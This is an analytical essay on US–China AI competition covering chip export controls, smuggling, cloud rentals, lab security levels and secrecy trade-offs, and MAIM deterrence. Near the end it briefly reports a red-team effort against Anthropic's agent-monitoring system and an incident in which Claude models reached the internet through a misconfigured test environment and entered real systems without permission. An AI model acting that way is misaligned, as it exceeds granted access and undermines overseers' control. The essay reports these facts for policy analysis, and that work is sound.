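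Beijing approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November, about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). By then, Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, without giving a public reason.

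An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had more than half the computing power of Colossus 2. Part of China's shortage in late 2026 was therefore Beijing's choice. If Beijing had believed that its companies needed only a stolen recipe to match OpenAI, it would presumably have let the chips in.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Some chips reach China illegally. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Business Today reports a larger allegation, that a Shanghai company called Litong helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth $7.5 billion, into China. If those were H100-class chips and one developer had them all, a 90-day training run at 35 percent utilization would reach 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat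 more than xAI used for Grok 4. No court has tested the Litong allegation, and smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers.

Enforcement has been uneven. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), there were reports that the Commerce Department had deliberately ignored smuggling. In October 2026, a Chinese university that has close ties to the military and was on the American export blacklist bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier.

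Until recently, a Chinese company could also legally rent restricted chips abroad, because American law covered the sale of a chip and not its use over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. Nvidia still reported $7.9 billion in revenue from customers headquartered in China, about 8 percent of its total, in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Kessler called H200 deliveries to China trivial that same month. Both can be true because Nvidia counts customers by headquarters, so its figure may include equipment installed in other countries.

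A Commerce Department rule restricting access to rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). Linked sites count as one, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between them. If the data centre won't disclose who owns its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knows of the restricted use. The rule also covers customers in third countries that train models for Chinese companies (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, with some exceptions.

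Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 90 days at 35 percent use they could perform:

*750 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP*

That is half the estimated training compute of R1 and 1/250 of Grok 4's, so the limit allows small projects but not a frontier training run.

Commerce will consider licence applications for larger rentals case by case (Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)), and computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt. A data centre that later begins such rentals needs a licence even for chips it already has (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027. If a training run then takes three months, the rule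 can hardly affect finished Chinese models before mid-2027.

### What Commerce did to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to models as well as chips. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, which the government had not ordered (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

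Commerce had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to a later Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026). Anthropic accepted that a narrow technique might exist, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique exposed only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also says that the government presented its evidence only verbally.

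Commerce based the letter on two legal powers. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce often sends such private letters to chip exporters about particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

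Mayer Brown's lawyers say the order was new in two other ways. Commerce had previously controlled at most a model's weights, not the model itself. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet without receiving its code isn't an export. A bill to give Commerce power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

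The restrictions lasted 18 days. A second letter on 26 June let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, but the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place (Fortune (2026)). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Because Commerce dropped the order so soon, the legal questions remain largely open. The November rule on rented chips avoids those questions by attaching the licence to the hardware a data centre receives. The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, which was never enforced.

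A control like June's can stop a Chinese company from querying a model, and so from distilling it, but not from using a method that a researcher remembers. June's control also hurt allies, whose businesses and governments lost access without warning, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) stresses. Chip controls are the only part of American export policy that could hold back a Chinese developer that already knows the method.

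### Ten times the chips, with old or new methods

A simple model shows how much a leak of methods could be worth. Suppose American developers have *C* times as much compute as Chinese ones, algorithmic efficiency grows *g*-fold a year, and Chinese developers use methods that are *m* months old. The gap in effective compute (compute times efficiency) is then:

*C × g^(m/12)*

The table assumes a tenfold American lead in compute. It also converts each gap into a lag, which is how long ago American developers had the effective compute that Chinese developers have now. This conversion assumes that frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the lag in months is 12 × ln(gap) ÷ ln(15).

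| Age of Chinese developers' methods | Gap if efficiency triples yearly | Lag | Gap if efficiency grows sixfold yearly | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30-fold | 15 months | 60-fold | 14 months |
| 3 months | 13-fold | 11 months | 16-fold | 10 months |
| None (instant access) | 10-fold | 10 months | 10-fold | 8 months |

In this model, a Chinese developer using year-old methods would save five or six months if it instead learned every American technique instantly. It would still be eight to ten months behind because of its chips, so equal access to chips would help it more than perfect spying.

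Both rates of efficiency growth are uncertain. The threefold rate is close to RAND's 2.8-fold, which is based on data ending in 2023. The sixfold rate is an assumption about how fast progress might be now, and would halve the compute needed for a given result every 4.6 months. If the halving time were 14 months, efficiency would grow 1.8-fold a year, and a developer with year-old methods would face an 18-fold gap. If it were five months, efficiency would grow 5.3-fold a year, and the gap would be 53-fold.

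Progress is also more uneven than a single rate implies. According to Epoch AI, the step to reasoning models improved efficiency much more than most innovations do, so missing an idea like that could set a developer back more than missing a year of small refinements. Epoch AI also says that some innovations, including the transformer, save more compute as training runs get larger. A company with few chips would then gain less from learning them than the laboratory that invented them did.

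The tenfold lead in compute is an equally rough estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, but those are two start-ups, and Alibaba and ByteDance are far bigger. Anthropic cites a study that estimates the national gap at about 11-fold if the United States tightens its controls. It also cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, so the gap grows from 25-fold to 50-fold. But that comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and every chip that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent, and not all of Nvidia's customers are American. If the true lead is only fivefold, the gaps in the threefold column fall to 15, 6.6 and 5.

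### Where the formula goes wrong

The model predicts longer lags than testers have measured. Chinese models trail American ones by about four to eight months on most published measures. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that is a 2.5-fold to sixfold gap in effective compute, well under tenfold. Distillation and benchmarks that overstate what Chinese models can do may account for much of the difference, and the largest Chinese companies may have more compute than the model assumes. A tenfold gap in inputs also doesn't produce a tenfold gap in AI capabilities.

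The formula also counts a method's benefit from the moment a developer learns it. In practice, using the method takes a new training run, and with a tenth of the chips, a run that takes an American laboratory 90 days would take 900. A Chinese developer would train a smaller model instead and give up some of the benefit. This strengthens the case for controls, because leaked methods are less useful to a company with few chips.

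A leak could also make up for missing chips in a way the formula doesn't include. Suppose a Chinese company has 100 units of compute and spends 80 on experiments and 20 on its final training run, while an American rival has 1,000 units and divides them the same way. The American final run is ten times as large. If leaked notes about which ideas fail let the Chinese company skip three-quarters of its experiments, it could put 80 units into its final run, and the American run would be only 2.5 times as large.

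That would be a serious objection to relying on chip controls, but there is little sign of it happening on that scale. Epoch AI takes MiniMax's and Zhipu AI's heavy spending on experiments as evidence that borrowed knowledge hasn't replaced their own testing. Its figures don't cover every Chinese company, and a developer with excellent sources would have no reason to disclose how few experiments it needed.

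The model doesn't apply to stolen weights, because the thief needs no training run. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 20 H200s could just hold them and a few more could run the system. The sizes of the leading American models are secret, but even one several times larger would need only about a hundred chips. Export controls can't keep so few chips from a government, since a blacklisted university could buy two.

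Export controls would still limit how widely a thief could use a stolen model. At 25 chips a copy, running a thousand copies to search for software flaws or do AI research would take 25,000 chips. An intelligence service could get that many, but offering the model to every Chinese business would take far more. The stolen model would also start to become outdated immediately, and training its successor would require about as much compute as American labs use.

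### Three views of whether the controls work

Epoch AI, Anthropic and the critics of controls make different predictions about how far behind Chinese models will be.

| View | What it predicts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: compute matters most | The lag stays steady or grows as long as the compute gap does | The lag on Epoch AI's broad index was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026 |
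| Anthropic: controls work, but loopholes undo them | The lag is a few months now, and could be 12 to 24 by 2028 if the loopholes close | The lag is a few months, and the main loopholes were open until November 2026 |
| Critics: controls teach China to manage without American technology | The lag shrinks as Chinese developers become more efficient and get better domestic chips | Chinese efficiency research has grown, but the lag hasn't shrunk |

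Epoch AI attributes the roughly constant lag to a compute gap that hasn't changed much either. It thinks the lag is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and might widen as American companies finish their largest data centres. It quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying the gap may already be widening. Epoch AI considers the longer run uncertain, because China may learn to make enough good chips of its own.

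Anthropic goes further and credits the controls with most of the American advantage. It argues that compute also leads to better algorithms, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, and that this effect will strengthen as models do more of the research. It attributes China's short lag to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy, and its argument is hard to refute while these loopholes exist, because supporters can blame any Chinese success on them. The November rule makes the argument easier to test. If officials enforce the rule and Chinese models are still only four to eight months behind in 2028, Anthropic's forecast will have been wrong.

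Critics reply that pressure has made Chinese developers stronger. Jin and colleagues studied forks, which are copies of a software project that developers make to modify it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards work on compressing models and running them efficiently. These associations don't show that the controls caused the changes. ChatGPT came out weeks after the first chip rule and could have prompted much of the same activity. Forks also measure interest in open software, not the ability to match a frontier model.

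Chinese developers could cancel a tenfold compute gap through greater efficiency only if their methods were ahead of American ones. They would need a lead of about two years if efficiency triples each year, and 15 months even if it grows sixfold. They would also have to keep their methods secret. But Chinese companies have become more open, according to the critics' own evidence, and Epoch AI points out that companies with plenty of compute can copy open work as easily as anyone. If the controls did push China towards open models, they may have given American laboratories a better view of Chinese methods than Beijing has of American ones.

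Critics have a stronger argument about chips, which is that the controls pushed China to build its own industry. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure that had given Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to advance (SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years. But Huang wanted to sell chips to China, and a domestic producer's share rises whenever imports fall, even if it makes few chips. Anthropic adds that Beijing was spending heavily on chipmaking years before the controls. Still, Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s suggests that it now values its own chip industry above quick access to American hardware. If that industry reaches large volumes in the 2030s, the controls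 may have given the US a few years of advantage while helping to create a permanent rival.

The short record fits Epoch AI's view best. China's lag has stayed at several months while the US tightened and loosened its export controls and people evaded them. That is weak evidence about what strict controls would do, because nobody has tried them for long enough.

### Does visibility strengthen the case?

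The effect of leaks on the case for chip controls depends on what they reveal to Beijing. Knowing that a model exists, or what it can do, changes the case little, because that doesn't give a developer what it needs to train one. It may give the government a stronger motive to smuggle chips and to make its own.

If Beijing learns US methods, the case for export controls gets stronger, because the chip shortage becomes the main constraint left on Chinese developers. In the model where efficiency triples each year, chips account for ten of the 15 months of lag when Chinese methods are a year old, and for the whole ten-month lag when methods leak immediately. The controls also lengthen the time China needs to use what it learns, which is often the longest step in copying an advance. But leaks shorten the US lead even if no chips reach China, so the controls won't preserve a lead of several years.

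Theft of model weights weakens the case for export controls. A thief who takes a new model in its first week immediately gets what the controls were meant to delay by ten months, and needs perhaps a hundred chips to run it. The value of keeping hundreds of thousands of chips out of China therefore depends partly on how well a few American companies guard their servers.

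## How much could laboratories keep secret, and at what cost?

American laboratories can guard their models' weights much better than their methods. The weights are enormous files that can stay on a few servers, while dozens of people may know a method that can be explained in a sentence. Tighter security for either would slow the laboratories' work and make it harder for outsiders to check.

### RAND's scales for weights and methods

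In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which ranks protection from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a separate scale for algorithmic insights. On both scales, each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a laboratory could probably stop. The staff and budgets below are for one operation.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures for protecting insights |
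|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions on important computers |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments; no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's resources | Networks cut off from the internet; strict rules on foreign travel |
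| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists with several years and $1 billion | Security clearance for staff; no remote work on insights |

RAND is more cautious about level 5, where it says only that a laboratory could plausibly claim to stop most such operations.

The measures that protect insights are in addition to those that protect weights. At level 1, a laboratory uses multifactor authentication and encrypts its disks. From level 2, it stores weights only on servers, not on laptops. According to Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official quoted in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, a company that wanted to get beyond level 3 would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control its suppliers more closely and give fewer employees access.

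The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for keeping secrets from China. RAND estimates that each of the leading cyber powers could carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that level 4 should stop. A laboratory at level 3 is therefore exposed to operations that a large intelligence service could run routinely, even if no leader has made it a priority.

### How ideas get out

For the 2026 study, RAND consulted 20 specialists in AI and security, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. Its researchers also held follow-up interviews and reviewed published work, including accounts of past espionage. They identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights. Most also threaten weights, but six apply only to insights, including drawing information out of someone in conversation, recruiting a former employee and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

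The participants thought attackers at every level, even amateurs, could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees or staff who fall for a trick. These methods need little technical skill and succeed mainly because people make mistakes or a company has poor procedures, so better defences against hacking would stop only some of them.

The five-point ratings are less precise than they look, because the researchers calculated them from the total yes-or-no answers participants gave about each kind of attack. A high score means that many participants thought an attack was possible, not that spies often use it. Participants also disagreed about soundproof rooms and shielding against stray electronic signals. Some with a background in cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential. The known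 thefts from laboratories used simpler methods than these defenses are meant to stop, but former intelligence officers may know of cases they can't discuss.

An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 supports the emphasis on people and procedures. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a security blog. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had reached the weights. But a contractor working for a competitor could have used that time to test the model and collect its answers for distillation.

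### Why a file is easier to guard than a sentence

A laboratory can make weights hard to steal by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold them. A limit of one megabyte a second would still let the servers send customers about 250,000 tokens a second, at four bytes a token. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, so copying it would take 32 days even if the thief used the whole connection. The limit would do little to protect training methods, because a two-kilobyte note on how the laboratory trained the model would take two milliseconds to send.

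Insights also have to be shared widely, because engineers can't work on code they can't see or solve a problem nobody will describe to them. RAND proposes dividing the knowledge into compartments. At level 2, teams avoid sharing sensitive work with people who don't need it. At level 3, a laboratory keeps a list of who belongs to each compartment and uses technical controls to keep everyone else out. At level 4, it encrypts each compartment separately, so a spy who gets a job at the laboratory should obtain only part of the knowledge. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

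A laboratory at level 4 can also use "canary traps". It gives slightly different false details to different people, and if one version turns up elsewhere, the laboratory knows where to look for the source. This may identify the person responsible, but only after information has leaked.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The rating covers protection of weights, not methods, and doesn't mean that anyone has stolen a model.

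Anthropic had already admitted much of this in its August 2026 risk report, which is stronger evidence than an anonymous source because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. As rud.is explains, they are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no other frontier developer could stop these attackers either. RAND's level 3 covers insiders as senior as a member of the research team, so Anthropic's exclusions are consistent with a rating just below that level.

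Anthropic also expects model weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, giving attackers more places to try. AI models are improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can adapt. As laboratories block distillation and check customers more carefully, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. A laboratory could therefore fall to a lower level on RAND's scale even if it kept all its protections.

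The stolen model could be dangerous as well as valuable. In the same week as the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. In a joint statement with other officials, the agency added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that protecting advanced models was a matter of national security and required companies and governments to cooperate. OpenAI said that protecting its models was a priority and that it used several layers of defence, including its own AI. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies as summarised in Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*.

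### What the laboratories have changed

OpenAI sped up its efforts to tighten security after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Babel's Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report. It kept much of its technology on offline computers and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. To protect model weights, it blocked all internet connections it had not specifically approved.

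OpenAI had already started using compartments, which it called tents, in the summer of 2024. Staff working on o1, then code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague belonged to the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the model in a shared office. The tents can't explain how the method stayed secret for ten months, because OpenAI introduced them only a few months before releasing o1. Perhaps staff were discreet without them, or competitors didn't know what to ask.

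In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections for its model weights against non-state attackers, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access. By August 2026 it listed ten controls, among them physical security keys, a rule that only approved programs can run, and hourly logins for people with special access to its cloud systems. The public version of its risk report leaves out the weaknesses of six of the ten and doesn't identify which six, so outsiders can't judge how well most of the controls work.

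On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would exchange information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage, especially distillation. They planned to share it through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. Pooling their records should make it easier to spot a distiller that spreads its requests across several companies. It would help less in catching an employee who reveals a training method in conversation.

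Competition law limits what laboratories can share with each other. The US government said in 2014 that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break the law, but made an exception for information that reveals business details or affects prices. Records of a distillation campaign could include both, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank. The Trump administration proposed a government-led centre for sharing information about AI threats in July 2025, but by February 2026 officials had set no date for opening it.

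Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American counterintelligence had not kept up either. The White House had told security agencies to help protect AI, but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence programme like the one for quantum technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Rosen wants the government to give laboratories classified threat assessments and specialist help. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 people from industry, government and research, reaches a similar conclusion. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, but their case for government help doesn't depend on buying Irregular's services, since no private company can collect intelligence on the MSS the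 way the NSA can.

### What stronger security would cost

RAND's participants largely agreed that higher security levels would work better and cost a great deal, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. A laboratory can reach level 2 with little disruption, but it will notice the restrictions at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 would probably change how it operates.

Compartments slow research because useful ideas often combine work from different areas. Compartments can also hide failures from other teams. In the earlier example, a colleague who remembered failed ideas cut a team's average search from 10.5 weeks to three. If those failures were in another compartment, the team would lose that saving, and the laboratory would pay for the same failed experiments twice.

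Rules that exclude foreign staff have a similar effect on a larger scale. Suppose a team of ten includes four foreign nationals, and the government classifies a training method as controlled technology. Explaining the method to any of the four could be a deemed export. Without licences, only six of the ten could work on it, and the number of pairs who could discuss it would fall by two-thirds, from 45 to 15.

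Something similar happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order covered the company's own foreign employees for two weeks. The government hasn't applied such an order to training methods in general, and doing so would be hard to enforce because file-transfer logs can show who opened a document but can't capture what colleagues tell each other in conversation.

Vetting only the people with access to the most valuable secrets is less damaging, but it still takes time, and a rival can hire a good candidate who is waiting for approval. Government clearances, which normally go only to citizens, would exclude many current researchers. Staff who feel distrusted may also leave. Babel notes that the tighter rules of 2025 came amid concern about rising xenophobia in American technology companies, where many skilled staff are of Asian origin.

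Isolation mainly delays products. A laboratory can train a model on a network with no outside connection, but to serve customers it has to put copies of the weights in many data centres, some owned by other companies, and connect them to the internet. If it waits until every site meets a higher security standard, customers get the model later. At level 4, RAND's measures also rule out AI coding assistants that run on somebody else's machines. At level 5, a laboratory couldn't make exceptions to the rules even when important systems fail.

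### What outsiders would no longer see

Secrecy can also hide problems from people who might help fix them. In February and March 2026, an employee of the testing organisation METR spent three weeks trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by August, according to rud.is. If security rules had kept the employee out, those weaknesses would have remained for a spy or a misbehaving model to find.

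Anthropic tries to protect its secrets while still allowing some outside review. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) omits text that would aid misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information, but the company gave METR the full version and asked whether the redactions were justified. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, arguing in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the company had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

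The public gains less from this arrangement. Readers of the August report know that Anthropic's monitoring has gaps, but the company described some of them only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search results and training data. This is sensible, because a published list of gaps would also help an attacker, but readers have to trust Anthropic and the reviewers it chose.

Access for outsiders carries risks too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a misconfigured test environment run by another company let Claude models reach the internet, and they got into real computer systems without permission. Nobody stole a model, but each new partner adds a chance of mistakes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless called in December for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.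 A few vetted reviewers add little to the number of people who already know a laboratory's secrets, so excluding them would remove a useful check for very little protection.

Regulators need to know about thefts as well as dangerous models. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts the unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. That wouldn't cover the 2023 breach at OpenAI, which involved fragments of its methods but no weights. Under this definition, companies would be most open about the thefts that are easiest to detect, and the US government would still hear little about stolen methods.

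### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for strict secrecy in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected American companies to build artificial general intelligence within a few years, and thought their weak security was giving China the main secrets behind it. He wrote that thousands of people at the laboratories had access to the most important ideas, and that the companies did almost no background checks.

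Aschenbrenner wanted isolated data centres with military-grade protection, researchers working in sealed rooms built for classified material, and staff who accept constant monitoring and less freedom to change jobs. He wanted equally strict protection for the data centres that serve customers. He thought this would require government involvement. A security expert had told him that even if private companies did everything they could to protect the weights, China could probably steal them if it made that its top priority.

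He thought methods needed protection sooner than weights. He estimated that stolen methods could be worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power to China, and predicted that the laboratories would leak crucial breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. At the efficiency growth rates used earlier, new methods take 15 to 25 months to produce a tenfold gain, so his estimate is plausible for a developer that would otherwise be that far behind.

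His prediction has held up less well. He singled out reinforcement learning and AI-generated training data as sources of the next breakthrough, and Chinese developers did build strong reasoning models within his two years. But they did so after OpenAI had released o1, and competitors could have learned from that product that the approach worked even if OpenAI's internal security had been perfect.

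Aschenbrenner is encouraged by quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. These firms show that a company can protect small, valuable ideas, but secrecy is easier for them than for AI laboratories because they only trade with their methods, while laboratories sell the public a product that anyone can query.

Critics of strict security say that it would slow American laboratories too much, or that America can stay ahead by moving faster even if ideas leak. Buck Shlegeris doubts how much "secret sauce" the laboratories have. If he is right, strict rules would protect little, which supports the critics. Aschenbrenner replies that a 10 percent slowdown is a problem for one company if its competitors don't share it, but worthwhile for the country if every laboratory accepts it. He argues that research at 90 percent of its speed would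 still give America an advantage, while constant theft would leave it with none.

Whether secrecy is worth the slower research depends on how long the secrets last. Suppose security measures put Chinese developers' methods *d* more months out of date but slow American research on algorithms by a fraction *s*. If Chinese research continues at the same pace, the slowdown cancels the benefit after *d* ÷ (12*s*) years.

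| Extra delay before methods reach China | Slowdown in American research | Time until the slowdown cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 percent | 10 years |
| 12 months | 50 percent | 2 years |
| 2 months | 10 percent | 20 months |

Nobody has measured either number, and Aschenbrenner offers 10 percent only as an illustration. The formula also overstates the harm from the slowdown if Chinese developers rely on American ideas, because they would slow down too. But the formula does show that his argument holds for measures that keep a method secret for a year, and fails for burdensome measures that most ideas would leak out despite.

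He also exaggerates the harm from leaked methods. Even if every method leaked, American laboratories would keep the eight-to-ten-month lead that the earlier model attributes to chips. Constant theft of weights would remove most of that lead, so his case for secrecy is strongest for weights, which he considered less urgent than methods in 2024.

Aschenbrenner is right that one laboratory can't easily accept a burden its competitors avoid, which is an argument for common rules. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". He is also right that preparation has to start early. RAND warns that the isolated buildings and cleared staff required for level 5 could take years to arrange. A company that begins only when it has a model worth stealing will have to delay the model or use it without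 enough protection.

### What is worth protecting?

The four levels of visibility differ in how hard they are to hide and in what secrecy costs.

| What an outsider might get | How hard it is to protect | Main cost of protecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Hard against a state, but the easiest of the four | Delayed products and expensive data centres |
| Method | Very hard once many staff know it | Slower research and fewer eligible staff |
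| Capability | Hard once outsiders test or use the model | Less warning for defenders and regulators |
| Existence | Hardest | Less public oversight, for little gain |

Model weights deserve the most protection, because a stolen set is useful immediately and few employees need access to the whole file. Moving from level 3 to level 4 would slow laboratories somewhat and cost them some money, but it wouldn't require restricting every conversation among researchers. RAND accepts that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for weights and stay at level 2 for insights.

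Level 2 seems too low for the few methods that matter most, and level 4 seems too burdensome to apply to all methods. RAND suggests several properties that a laboratory could use to choose a level for each method. A training trick that works for several generations of models, and that outsiders can't infer from a model's answers, justifies limiting access to a small, strictly vetted group. The general idea of a reasoning model needs protection only until release, when everyone can see it. Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail, so a laboratory could protect those details without locking down the whole company.

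Capabilities are often worth disclosing even if a laboratory could hide them. In December 2026, American officials announced the threat from the encryption discoveries without explaining the techniques. Chinese officials could read the warning too, but it gave banks and software companies a reason to start replacing vulnerable systems.

Laboratories gain the least from hiding a model's existence. Too many employees, testers and early customers know about it, and the company often has its own reasons to disclose it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an exploratory model called Model 2 that it didn't intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Beijing learned from the disclosure that Model 2 existed, but knowing that would not have helped a Chinese engineer build a similar model.

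## Is the world safer if Beijing can see, or if it cannot?

If American laboratories kept strict secrecy, China's government would have to guess what they were building, and it might assume the worst. Some strategists therefore think both countries would be safer if each could see enough of the other's work to stop a dangerous bid for AI dominance. In some formal models of technology races, however, seeing a rival's progress can increase the danger, because a team that learns its rival is close behind may neglect safety to stay ahead.

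### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known case for visibility comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote it. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect great powers to keep each other from building it first by threatening to wreck the attempt, and call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument has four premises:

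1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone.
2. Rival governments understand this and would rather sabotage the project than accept either outcome.
3. They have the means, because data centres are exposed to attack and laboratories' networks are easy to enter.
4. They can find out in time which project to attack.

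If all four hold, a government that tries to dominate through AI should expect to lose its project, and so has reason not to try.

Visibility matters most for the fourth premise. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible responses that starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the model turns out mediocre. Then come open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know the other's ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to admit inspectors, who could confirm that a data centre only serves customers.

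On this view, a rival that can't see what US labs are doing is dangerous. An official in Beijing can tell from satellite images that the Colossus 2 data center is enormous, but not whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to run thousands of AI systems that do research. If the official fears the second, they could decide that waiting for better evidence is riskier than attacking.

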